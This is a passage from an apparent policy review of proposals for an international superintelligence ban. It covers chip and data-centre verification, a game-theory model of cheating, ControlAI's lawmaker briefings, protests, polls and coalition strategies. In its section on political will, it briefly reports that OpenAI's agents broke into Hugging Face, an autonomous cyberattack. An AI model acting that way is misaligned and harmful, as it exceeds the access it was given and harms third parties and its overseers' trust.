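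This design has not yet been built, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. It would stop the operator from getting the results of a forbidden computation out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the computation itself. It also would not cover undeclared data centres. In 2025, Scher described the whole field of checking chip use as early-stage, partly because the inspected state owns the chips and can tamper with them.

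*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes a way to verify a treaty without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of every computing job. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors would mainly need a login. It would be very hard to hide a large training run from people with that much access. This is a convincing answer to the technical doubts about declared companies, but Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that someone would still have to look for undeclared projects.

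### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at detecting smaller data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal capacity, draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres and can be seen by satellite without anyone's permission. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the one open test they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better.

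Paper records also help. By a public count, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. If a state were hiding its chips, they could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. The most likely hiding places are underground or inside disguised industrial buildings. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged the seabed less likely.

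MIRI's draft requires owners to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but satellites reliably find clusters only at about 600 times that size. On the draft's own assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's legal ceiling, in about 12 days. Inspectors would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and honest owners to find clusters of this size. Scher hopes that companies able to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on chips will mostly obey the law. That hope is reasonable for companies, but it doesn't cover a government that hides the chips itself.

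A looser limit is much easier to police. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach. But these proposals would also allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's draft does.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the level of computing, in FLOP or an equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working. For satellite searches, it is roughly 10,000 H100s. This is not a problem for a treaty as long as a dangerous model requires far more chips than that. But the computing needed for a given model keeps falling, so the clusters that inspectors must be able to find are shrinking toward the breaking point.

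Suppose a dangerous model now takes about 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do in a year. If the computing required falls by a factor of *r* every year, after *t* years a secret project needs only 100,000 ÷ *r*^*t* H100s to train the same model in a year.

The result then depends on *r*, and estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60, which means the requirement halves every two months. The table uses 3, the figure underlying MIRI's draft, along with 10 and 60.

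| Yearly fall in computing needed | Project shrinks to 10,000 H100s after | To 1,000 after | To 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 2.1 years |

Satellites would be useful for about two years at the slowest of these rates, and for little more than half a year at the fastest. Newer chips make satellites even less useful, because they fit the same capacity into a smaller building.

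The example assumes that progress would continue at its old pace under a treaty, which it might not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If this is typical of such innovations, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the fall in computing needs. However, the paper extrapolates this finding from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

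*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) points the other way. It examines 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimates that researchers could have developed half of them even under a cap of eight H100 chips. The two findings could both be right, because the half that needed few chips may account for only a small part of the total gain. In that case, a cap on computing would slow progress considerably without stopping it.

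A treaty could also suddenly become unworkable. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a handful can run it once it exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the best openly available models, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find every cluster able to run it. Better methods of spreading a training run over many small sites would also undermine verification. Barnett warns that governments may recognise such a change only after it has happened, and recommends tracking chips now, before any agreement on limits.

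### Checking limits on research

MIRI's draft also limits research for this reason, and these limits are even harder to check because a new training method may be only a few lines of code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, five of which work more by preventing violations than by detecting them.

Known AI companies are easier to monitor than hidden ones. MIRI's draft allows auditors. Inspectors could also require researchers to register their plans in advance, and could have an AI system read all new code and report only what looks illegal. They could also test a company's new models, because if a model were more capable than the permitted methods could explain, someone had probably done forbidden research.

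To detect secret projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. There might be tens of thousands of people to watch, including researchers outside the leading companies. Scher also expects most researchers to give up the work once it is a crime, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

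One of the better verification ideas relies on the fact that many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team with a few dozen chips would eventually want to test its methods on a large cluster, and inspectors would be monitoring the largest ones. They could check the training code for methods that nobody had published before the ban. The team could still work in secret, but inspectors could keep it from using the largest clusters.

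Any weakness in the search for chips weakens the plan. Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automating AI research makes it harder. As long as the research needs human experts, a government has to recruit them, and somebody may notice or talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the right model. Interviews, lie detectors and rewards for informants do not work on AI systems. Scher sees one small advantage in automation, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

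In 2025 Scher called the verification of research bans one of the weak points of MIRI's plan, and the longer catalogue a year later does not remove that weakness. Inspectors could probably keep the leading companies, where most of the expertise is now, from openly developing better methods. They could not rule out that a determined government had a small team at work.

### Would cheating pay?

To deter cheating, detection has to come early enough for the other side to respond, but it doesn't have to be certain. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries both pause, with one six months ahead of the other.

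The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. In Gan's main example, it supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would therefore need 12 months rather than six to catch up. The leader has those 12 months, called the response window, to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

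The longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower would need to catch up by cheating. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so an outside observer would see the same gap in capability throughout, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating one year into the pause would then need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7 months.

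The two governments' incentives form a prisoner's dilemma like the one described earlier. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. These payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of control over the technology, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe, which Gan sets at 10% if both pause and 40% if both race.

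If a country is caught cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race, with a payoff of 1. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2. The payoff from staying honest is 2.5, so cheating has no advantage once *p* reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. The less time there is to catch cheating, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%.

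Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. This gives Gan's condition for cooperation: the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains by cooperating. With *w* for the window in months and 27 for the cost of each unit of monitoring (one expected discovery per month), the condition is

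27 × ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* ≤ 1.5,

which holds as long as *w* is at least 6.9 months. The table shows how the gain disappears.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries could still deter cheating but would not find it worthwhile. If they also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research, and could verify it, cooperation would become safer and more valuable, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8 and would not break down then, because too little of the example's 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as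 much, there would be no agreement.

Nobody should read these months as a forecast. Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results are sensitive to other choices too:

- If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting would have the same effect.
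- A follower with as much computing as the leader, and still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement could even begin.
- The model treats it as decisive if the follower overtakes a leader that is standing still. In the main example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first, so if only that final finish mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

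The assumption about chips may be too pessimistic. A cheating follower in the model uses the whole of its growing stock, but inspectors who tracked new chips would limit it to the chips it had hidden. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also cap chip production, which would directly slow the stock's growth. The model is generous in another respect, because a 32% chance of detection is enough only for a government that just wants cheating to be a bad bet. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheat within the first 12-month window would need monitoring worth about 5.2 on the same scale, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

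Greater danger does not necessarily help an agreement hold, either. Gan also runs the model with a much higher risk, an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, when a race seems survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the agreement again requires giving up too much.

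### Secrecy, surveillance and force

Gan counts the cost of inspectors and equipment but leaves out the information a country gives up by letting them in. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this loss is the main problem. The same cluster may serve customers, military programmes and intelligence analysts. An inspector who checks how it is used also learns how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better analytical tools make this worse, because they let an adversary extract secrets from records that looked harmless when the inspectors collected them.

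Daley describes a loop in which governments that fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents at home use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Nobody can use an instrument to determine how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

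Choussat and Khoja reply that there is less to lose than governments think, since employees change jobs, researchers publish, and foreign agencies already steal what they want. This is a fair point about commercial secrets but much less persuasive for military data centres, which Barnett concedes states may refuse to open. Chatham House sees deadlock at present, because China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods, while the United States has no incentive to bind an industry it can regulate at home. The most effective method available, inspection from inside the companies, is thus also the one China is least likely to accept. Choussat and Khoja expect a serious shock to change minds. It might, but the Internet Governance Project's researchers are right that knowing how to verify an agreement does not make rivals sign it. They learned this when they tried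 to promote a neutral international body for identifying who carried out cyberattacks.

Some sceptics would give up on limiting development altogether. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a forum post, argues that because AI also writes software and helps discover drugs, enforcing a pause will do more economic harm as its use spreads. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that knowledge cannot be uninvented and that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead. That would leave useful AI alone, but it would still be hard to verify, because a dangerous use may need only a few chips and would be harder for inspectors to detect than a large training run.

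Whether a treaty would need worldwide surveillance depends on how much computing power a site must have before the treaty covers it. According to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspecting those would be a large job, but a far smaller one than monitoring all computing. If the threshold is 100 H100s, the number rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses each use as much electricity as one of these sites. A limit of 16 H100s, combined with monitoring of researchers' devices, would come much closer to the surveillance that the Internet Governance Project fears. Scher acknowledges that governments could abuse such powers for political repression. The surveillance objection therefore fails against a treaty that covers only the largest clusters, but it becomes stronger as dangerous models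 require less computing, because the treaty must then cover more people to do the same job. Barnett takes this as a reason to act soon, though a sceptic could equally take it as a reason not to start such a treaty.

The remaining claim is that nobody could enforce a treaty against a large state. Gan's model partly answers this, because the honest country doesn't have to coerce the one that cheats. It can resume its own work without anyone's permission. Choussat and Khoja add that either the United States or China could also disrupt the other's supply of chips. But resuming work means returning to the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and the threat works only if the cheating is discovered in time and the race still looks survivable. An agreement between the two countries could last as long as both preferred it to racing. The other signatories could make cheating less attractive,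 but they could not force either country to comply.

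## How do campaigners try to persuade governments?

No one could force the United States or China to keep an agreement it had come to dislike, so a treaty needs governments that want it. Campaigners disagree about whom to persuade first. ControlAI starts with individual legislators, and protest groups start with the public. A small coalition named after the Baruch Plan, a 1946 nuclear proposal, is trying to reach about a dozen people around President Trump. Others hope to organise the countries that buy American and Chinese AI.

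### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI's leaders accept that a nonprofit cannot negotiate a treaty. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, therefore starts with the ministers and diplomats who can. These officials seldom take bold positions unprompted, but they respond to colleagues, legislators, the press and voters. A ban would also mean giving up economic and military advantages, so they would support one only if the demand seemed to come from many directions at once. Miotti and colleagues think ignorance is the main obstacle. In most of their 300 or more meetings with lawmakers, they were the first to explain the risk of extinction to that politician.

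In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI adviser García Martínez describes arranging and running meetings with British parliamentarians. The adviser first looked for those with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then began writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than García Martínez expected, often after several reminders. The briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez starts by handing over the one-sentence statement of 2023 and waiting while the politician reads the signatories' names, because a stranger from a campaign group who opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction would have to prove it. The adviser then explains that companies train AI systems they do not fully understand, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first. The meeting ends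 with a request for a signature and an introduction to a colleague.

Most of the parliamentarians knew AI only from occasionally using a chatbot. One aide thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project because that was its job. García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch constant and tests new arguments in the rest.

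ControlAI manages its outreach to politicians as a company manages sales, counting how many pass each stage, from first contact to briefing, signature, public declaration and parliamentary action. Miotti and colleagues like this approach because even a new graduate can take one number and try to raise it. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

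Legislators sign different statements in different countries. British supporters agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but do not ask for a ban or a treaty. Canadian supporters want Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. Their June 2026 statement appears in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

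The fullest account of the British results comes from lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. They disclose this conflict of interest. The table combines their figures with those on ControlAI's pages.

| Country | Legislators briefed | What supporters ask for | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
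| United Kingdom | More than 150 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 by May 2026 |
| Canada | About 100 in nine months | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence | More than 30 |
| Germany | Part of a joint total with Canada | The same as in Canada | One named |

ControlAI counts more than 30 supporters in Canada, while AI Governance Tracker lists 16. One of those 16, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, which probably explains the difference. The German supporter is Matthias David Mieves. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by the spring of 2026.

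The number of lawmakers ControlAI has briefed has grown quickly. According to its *2025 Impact report*, the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and won more than 110 British supporters. ControlAI (2026) reported 279 lawmakers briefed as of March, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reported more than 400 by August. The list of British supporters stood at 125 in May and "over 125" in August, so recruitment in Britain may have levelled off while briefings continued elsewhere.

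About one in three of the politicians whom García Martínez met signed the statement, and the rate later rose to 48.5%. This rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. Even if all of the 160 or so British meetings counted towards this rate, they would have produced only about 78 supporters (160 × 0.485), so 40 or more of the 125 signatories must have signed some other way, for example by email. Of the 125, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which do not conduct foreign policy.

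ControlAI collected 125 parliamentarians' signatures in 16 months. lgonza compares it with eight other British campaigns and ranks it near the top for speed, at 94 parliamentarians a year, or about 31 for each of its three or so parliamentary staff. Zero Hour, a small climate group, recruited about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in twelve months. The comparison somewhat overstates ControlAI's relative speed, because it sets ControlAI's first 16 months against more than five years of Zero Hour's work, and the easiest supporters usually sign first. But every other campaign started with help that ControlAI lacked, such as founders inside Parliament, famous backers or a public that already cared.

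The eight campaigns differ much more in what followed. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in 2005. The campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, with the help of about 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 allied organisations. The government put a climate bill in its programme after 18 months, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion commits an MP to less than signing ControlAI's statement does, but the Big Ask changed government policy in about the time ControlAI has taken to collect its signatures.

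ControlAI can point to parliamentary activity, though none of it amounts to a change in government policy. Its supporters brought about two debates in the House of Lords, and in the one on 29 January 2026 a peer named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI's staff also testified at Canadian committee hearings. The clearest case is Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who joined the 125 supporters and then, in September 2026, introduced a bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports. Sponsoring a bill goes further than signing a piece of paper to end a meeting. But private members' bills very rarely become law, and the government has declined to support this one.

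Part of the reason may be that ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, who do not negotiate treaties. By lgonza's count, AI companies and their allies held at least 530 meetings about AI with British ministers between late 2024 and late 2025, while ControlAI held about one. These figures are not a fair measure of effort, since they leave out ControlAI's meetings with backbenchers.

Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and that $500 million would raise it to about 30%. Their record supports the claim that more staff would produce more briefings and signatures, but it can't be used to estimate how likely sympathetic legislators are to get rival governments to sign a treaty. The 10% estimate depends almost entirely on that likelihood.

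### Messages and marches

ControlAI also gives citizens online tools for writing to their representatives. By early 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used them to send over 160,000 messages. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly won five to ten parliamentary supporters. That is one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two meetings. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

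In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader argues that only a strong public movement can succeed, and that trying to persuade governments without going through the public leaves power where it should not be. ControlAI replied that its plan covers both the public and governments.

The public movement is still small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) put the turnout on 17 September at about two dozen. On 14 November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in the same city. La Nación reports about 100 in Paris and further rallies in Montreal, Berlin and Washington, where Nate Soares took part, and Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) also reports a march in New York. The organisers chose the weekend before Trump and Xi were due to hold a summit in Shenzhen.

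Other protesters make demands that Congress could meet without any other country's agreement. In October, activists in several American cities demonstrated under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes their demands as a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

The sixfold rise in San Francisco within two months was fast but started from a very low base, and there is no sign yet that any government has responded to the marches. The Big Ask, an earlier campaign that worked, was much larger, with 200,000 people in one country each writing to a particular MP. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which takes a minute to sign, has fewer signatures than that worldwide.

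### What the polls measure

García Martínez takes opinion polls to briefings because legislators pay more attention to issues their constituents care about. But campaigners seldom pass on the sample size or the exact question, and the wording makes a large difference to the results. The table gives results that campaigners and sympathetic writers cite, and describes the questions as they do. The British figures come from García Martínez, and the 97% from a volunteers' *Cheat sheet* for meetings with legislators. PauseAI cites the figures on a pause. Guerreschi, who wants President Trump to lead treaty talks, cites those on a treaty, loss of control and the destruction of humanity. The rest appear in Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*.

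| Who was asked | Question, as cited | Result | Pollster or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | AI needs rules | 97% agree | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 |
| British public | Developers must prove systems safe before release | 87% support | YouGov with ControlAI |
| British public | Create an AI regulator | 79% support | YouGov with ControlAI |
| US voters | A strong international AI treaty | 77% support | Not named |
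| Americans | AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm | About 75% agree | Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 |
| Americans | Local construction of AI data centres | 71% oppose | Gallup, 2026 |
| Americans | A pause in AI development | 64–69% support | Not named |
| US voters | Humans are likely to lose control of AI | 63% agree | Not named |
| US voters | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% agree | Not named |
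| Americans | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | Pew, 2026 |

A campaigner who wants to show overwhelming support can accurately cite the 97%, and an opponent can accurately cite the 50%. Almost everyone agrees that AI needs rules because the question doesn't specify which ones, so the answer gives legislators no guidance. The 77% for a treaty has the same weakness, because a respondent who wants shared safety tests and one who wants American and Chinese inspectors to approve every large training run would both say yes.

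Harsher wording also seems to lower agreement. The share of voters who predicted that AI would destroy humanity was ten points lower than the share who predicted that people would lose control of it. Sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But these polls come from different countries, years and pollsters. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to ask random halves of one sample different versions of a question.

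As cited, none of the poll questions mentions a trade-off, such as slower medical research under a treaty or the loss of the American lead over China under a pause. Governments will hear these objections. Polls like these are good evidence that a politician who supports regulation will not offend voters, but poor evidence that voters would reward a politician for ratifying a treaty with such trade-offs.

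### The people around the president

Briefing legislators in many countries takes years, and the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is trying a quicker approach. It is named after the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Guerreschi, its president, argues that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would fail without the United States and China. According to this argument, Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so the open question is whether someone can persuade Trump. The coalition has therefore identified about a dozen people who might influence him, including JD Vance, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Steve Bannon.

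The coalition's volunteers began by studying these people through more than 517 articles and videos. They wrote a memo of over 350 pages that profiles the psychology and philosophy of at least 15 of them and suggests ways to reach each one. In October 2025 the coalition made its first "persuasion tour" of the United States, and it planned a visit to Washington for February 2026. Ten organisations, including PauseAI, and more than 40 advisers have joined. The coalition has relied on only a single grant of $60,000 and 1,500 hours of unpaid work.

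The plan depends on two doubtful inferences. Guerreschi concludes from the profiles that most of the targets are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race to superintelligence, but published articles and videos are weak evidence of private opinions. Calling for global governance also does not commit a Chinese leader to letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Even a convinced president would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty, so campaigners would still have to do the slow work of persuading legislators.

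The outputs the coalition reports are pages, profiles, advisers and a tour. It was still asking readers for introductions to people who know Vance or Altman, so it had not yet reached them all. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Vance told AI companies in September 2026, "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop". The coalition hopes for remarks like this, but nothing connects this one to its work. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that in the same month Trump was resisting calls for more government oversight. At $60,000, the attempt may still be a reasonable long shot, but unlike ControlAI's funnel, it gives donors no way to tell whether it is getting closer to its goal.

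### Using the markets of middle powers

LaForge and Orr would start with the middle powers rather than the United States or China. They want these governments to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and audits, pool money for research institutes, share testing facilities and run a common system for reporting incidents. Developers would then face one set of tests, and a country with few experts of its own could rely on its partners' results. LaForge and Orr hope the United States and China would eventually adopt stronger safeguards too.

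ControlAI wants a coalition of countries strong enough to impose inspections and sanctions. It gives priority to the G7, whose members it considers powerful and open to democratic influence. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to build "a coalition of the willing" and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that ControlAI published the letter.

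The threat of losing access to a coalition's markets is strong when a rule costs a developer little and weak when the rule would end its business. In an invented example, a developer that earns $20 billion a year in those markets would comply with a demand for testing and audits that cost it $1 billion. But if the coalition demanded that it stop building more capable AI, and it expected its next models to earn an extra $50 billion a year elsewhere, it would do better to leave. Governments could therefore use market access to obtain safety standards much more easily than a ban on superintelligence. Restricting market access also only controls what a company sells, so a company barred from every market in the coalition could go on training models at home.

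The coalition would have its own collective action problem, because each member would be tempted to let a barred company in and enjoy its products while the others kept it out. Members would need to agree in advance on what happens to any that do this.

So far the strategy has produced endorsements. According to PYMNTS, more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be an early test of whether any of these leaders will make market access depend on it.

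### Must political will wait for a disaster?

Some people who share the campaigners' fears doubt that this persuasion will matter much. They expect AI itself to create the political will, once people lose their jobs to it or encounter systems that seem both capable and unfamiliar. On this view, campaigners should have an agreement ready for that moment. But the moment may come too late, when a developer already has a system that nobody can control and there is no time left to negotiate.

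Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. ControlAI had its 125 British supporters and two Lords debates by May, before the public knew of any dramatic incident. In March, a group of MPs had also tabled an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres and AI models in an emergency. In July, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* credits the incident in particular with making lawmakers more aware of the danger. By late September, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

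ControlAI had written the first of those bills and advised on the second. The incident seems to have drawn attention to the issue while the campaign supplied the text, and neither would likely have achieved as much alone. This can't be tested, because Britain had both at once. The resignation of the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI might kill everyone, also added to the alarm in the same weeks. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". That is sound safety advice, although Miotti's own campaign has made its fastest progress since the incident.

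### Extinction or electricity bills

ControlAI talks to politicians only about extinction. Miotti and colleagues think general public dislike of AI is useless and sometimes harmful, because a government under pressure will look for the easiest measure that quiets the complaints. They think only people who understand that superintelligence could kill everyone will insist on preventing it. ControlAI therefore refuses to support moratoriums on building data centres.

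This gives up many possible allies. In the American midterms of November 2026, voters in communities across the country decided roughly 45 ballot measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. No campaign about extinction has won anything comparable. Bernie Sanders has tried to bring the two causes together, proposing a moratorium on new data centres before the bill to ban superintelligence.

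However, those voters' motives support ControlAI's argument. They were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the White House had already asked technology companies and utilities to sign a pledge to protect households from higher bills. Such a pledge could satisfy these voters without slowing frontier AI. Campaigners can use more immediate harms to get attention, but they shouldn't count people who join for those reasons as treaty supporters.

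### How certain to sound

A related dispute is about tone. People told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign a text about extinction, but a third of those García Martínez met signed one, so blunt language clearly doesn't repel everyone. However, the British text attributes the warning to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, so a politician can sign it without personally predicting anything. García Martínez avoids opening with a personal claim for the same reason.

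Eliezer Yudkowsky is far less guarded, and protesters in November carried placards with the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics who also fear superintelligence think such near-certainty does harm, because it invites people to look for one way that control might be possible and, if they find it, conclude that the risk is small. That doesn't follow, since people working in a hurry can fail to solve a solvable problem. These critics would rather argue that, because informed estimates of the problem's difficulty range from easy to nearly impossible, nobody should risk everyone's life on the assumption that it is easy.

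The second argument is easier to defend, because it holds even if a particular expert turns out to be optimistic. ControlAI has been moving away from it. Its Canadian statement, like the German one, overstates the warning that company heads signed in 2023. Miotti has also written that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" about extinction. That is hard to accept, because a slower path would leave more time to study control, develop verification methods and negotiate the ban that Miotti wants.

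ControlAI could settle part of this dispute by randomly assigning legislators to a confident or a cautious version of its briefing. It already reserves a fifth of each briefing for new material and records who signs. A few hundred briefings would be enough to show any large difference in signing rates.

### Does asking for a ban hurt smaller measures?

An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable, but it can also give a government something easy to refuse. Britain offers some evidence, because ministers there have had to respond to both kinds of demand. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that when Sobel introduced the bill, the government declined to support it but left open the possibility of narrower measures on national security risks. The demand for a ban at least did not lead the government to rule out those measures.

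It is harder to tell whether this helped. The governing party had promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI before ControlAI recruited its first supporter, and supporters of the British statement only ask ministers to keep that promise. Without the campaign, a narrower law might therefore have passed anyway, or passed sooner.

ControlAI is also more flexible than its slogans suggest. It advised on the amendment about emergency shutdowns, which would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. It seems to accept smaller measures that treat superintelligence as a threat to national security and to reject those that do not, such as a data centre moratorium. Combining a ban with smaller measures in one bill is riskier. Sanders's bill includes a temporary pause, a new federal department and a permanent prohibition. Landes points out that these are separate demands, and a senator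 who wants only the department has to vote for all three or none.

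## What do earlier treaty campaigns show?

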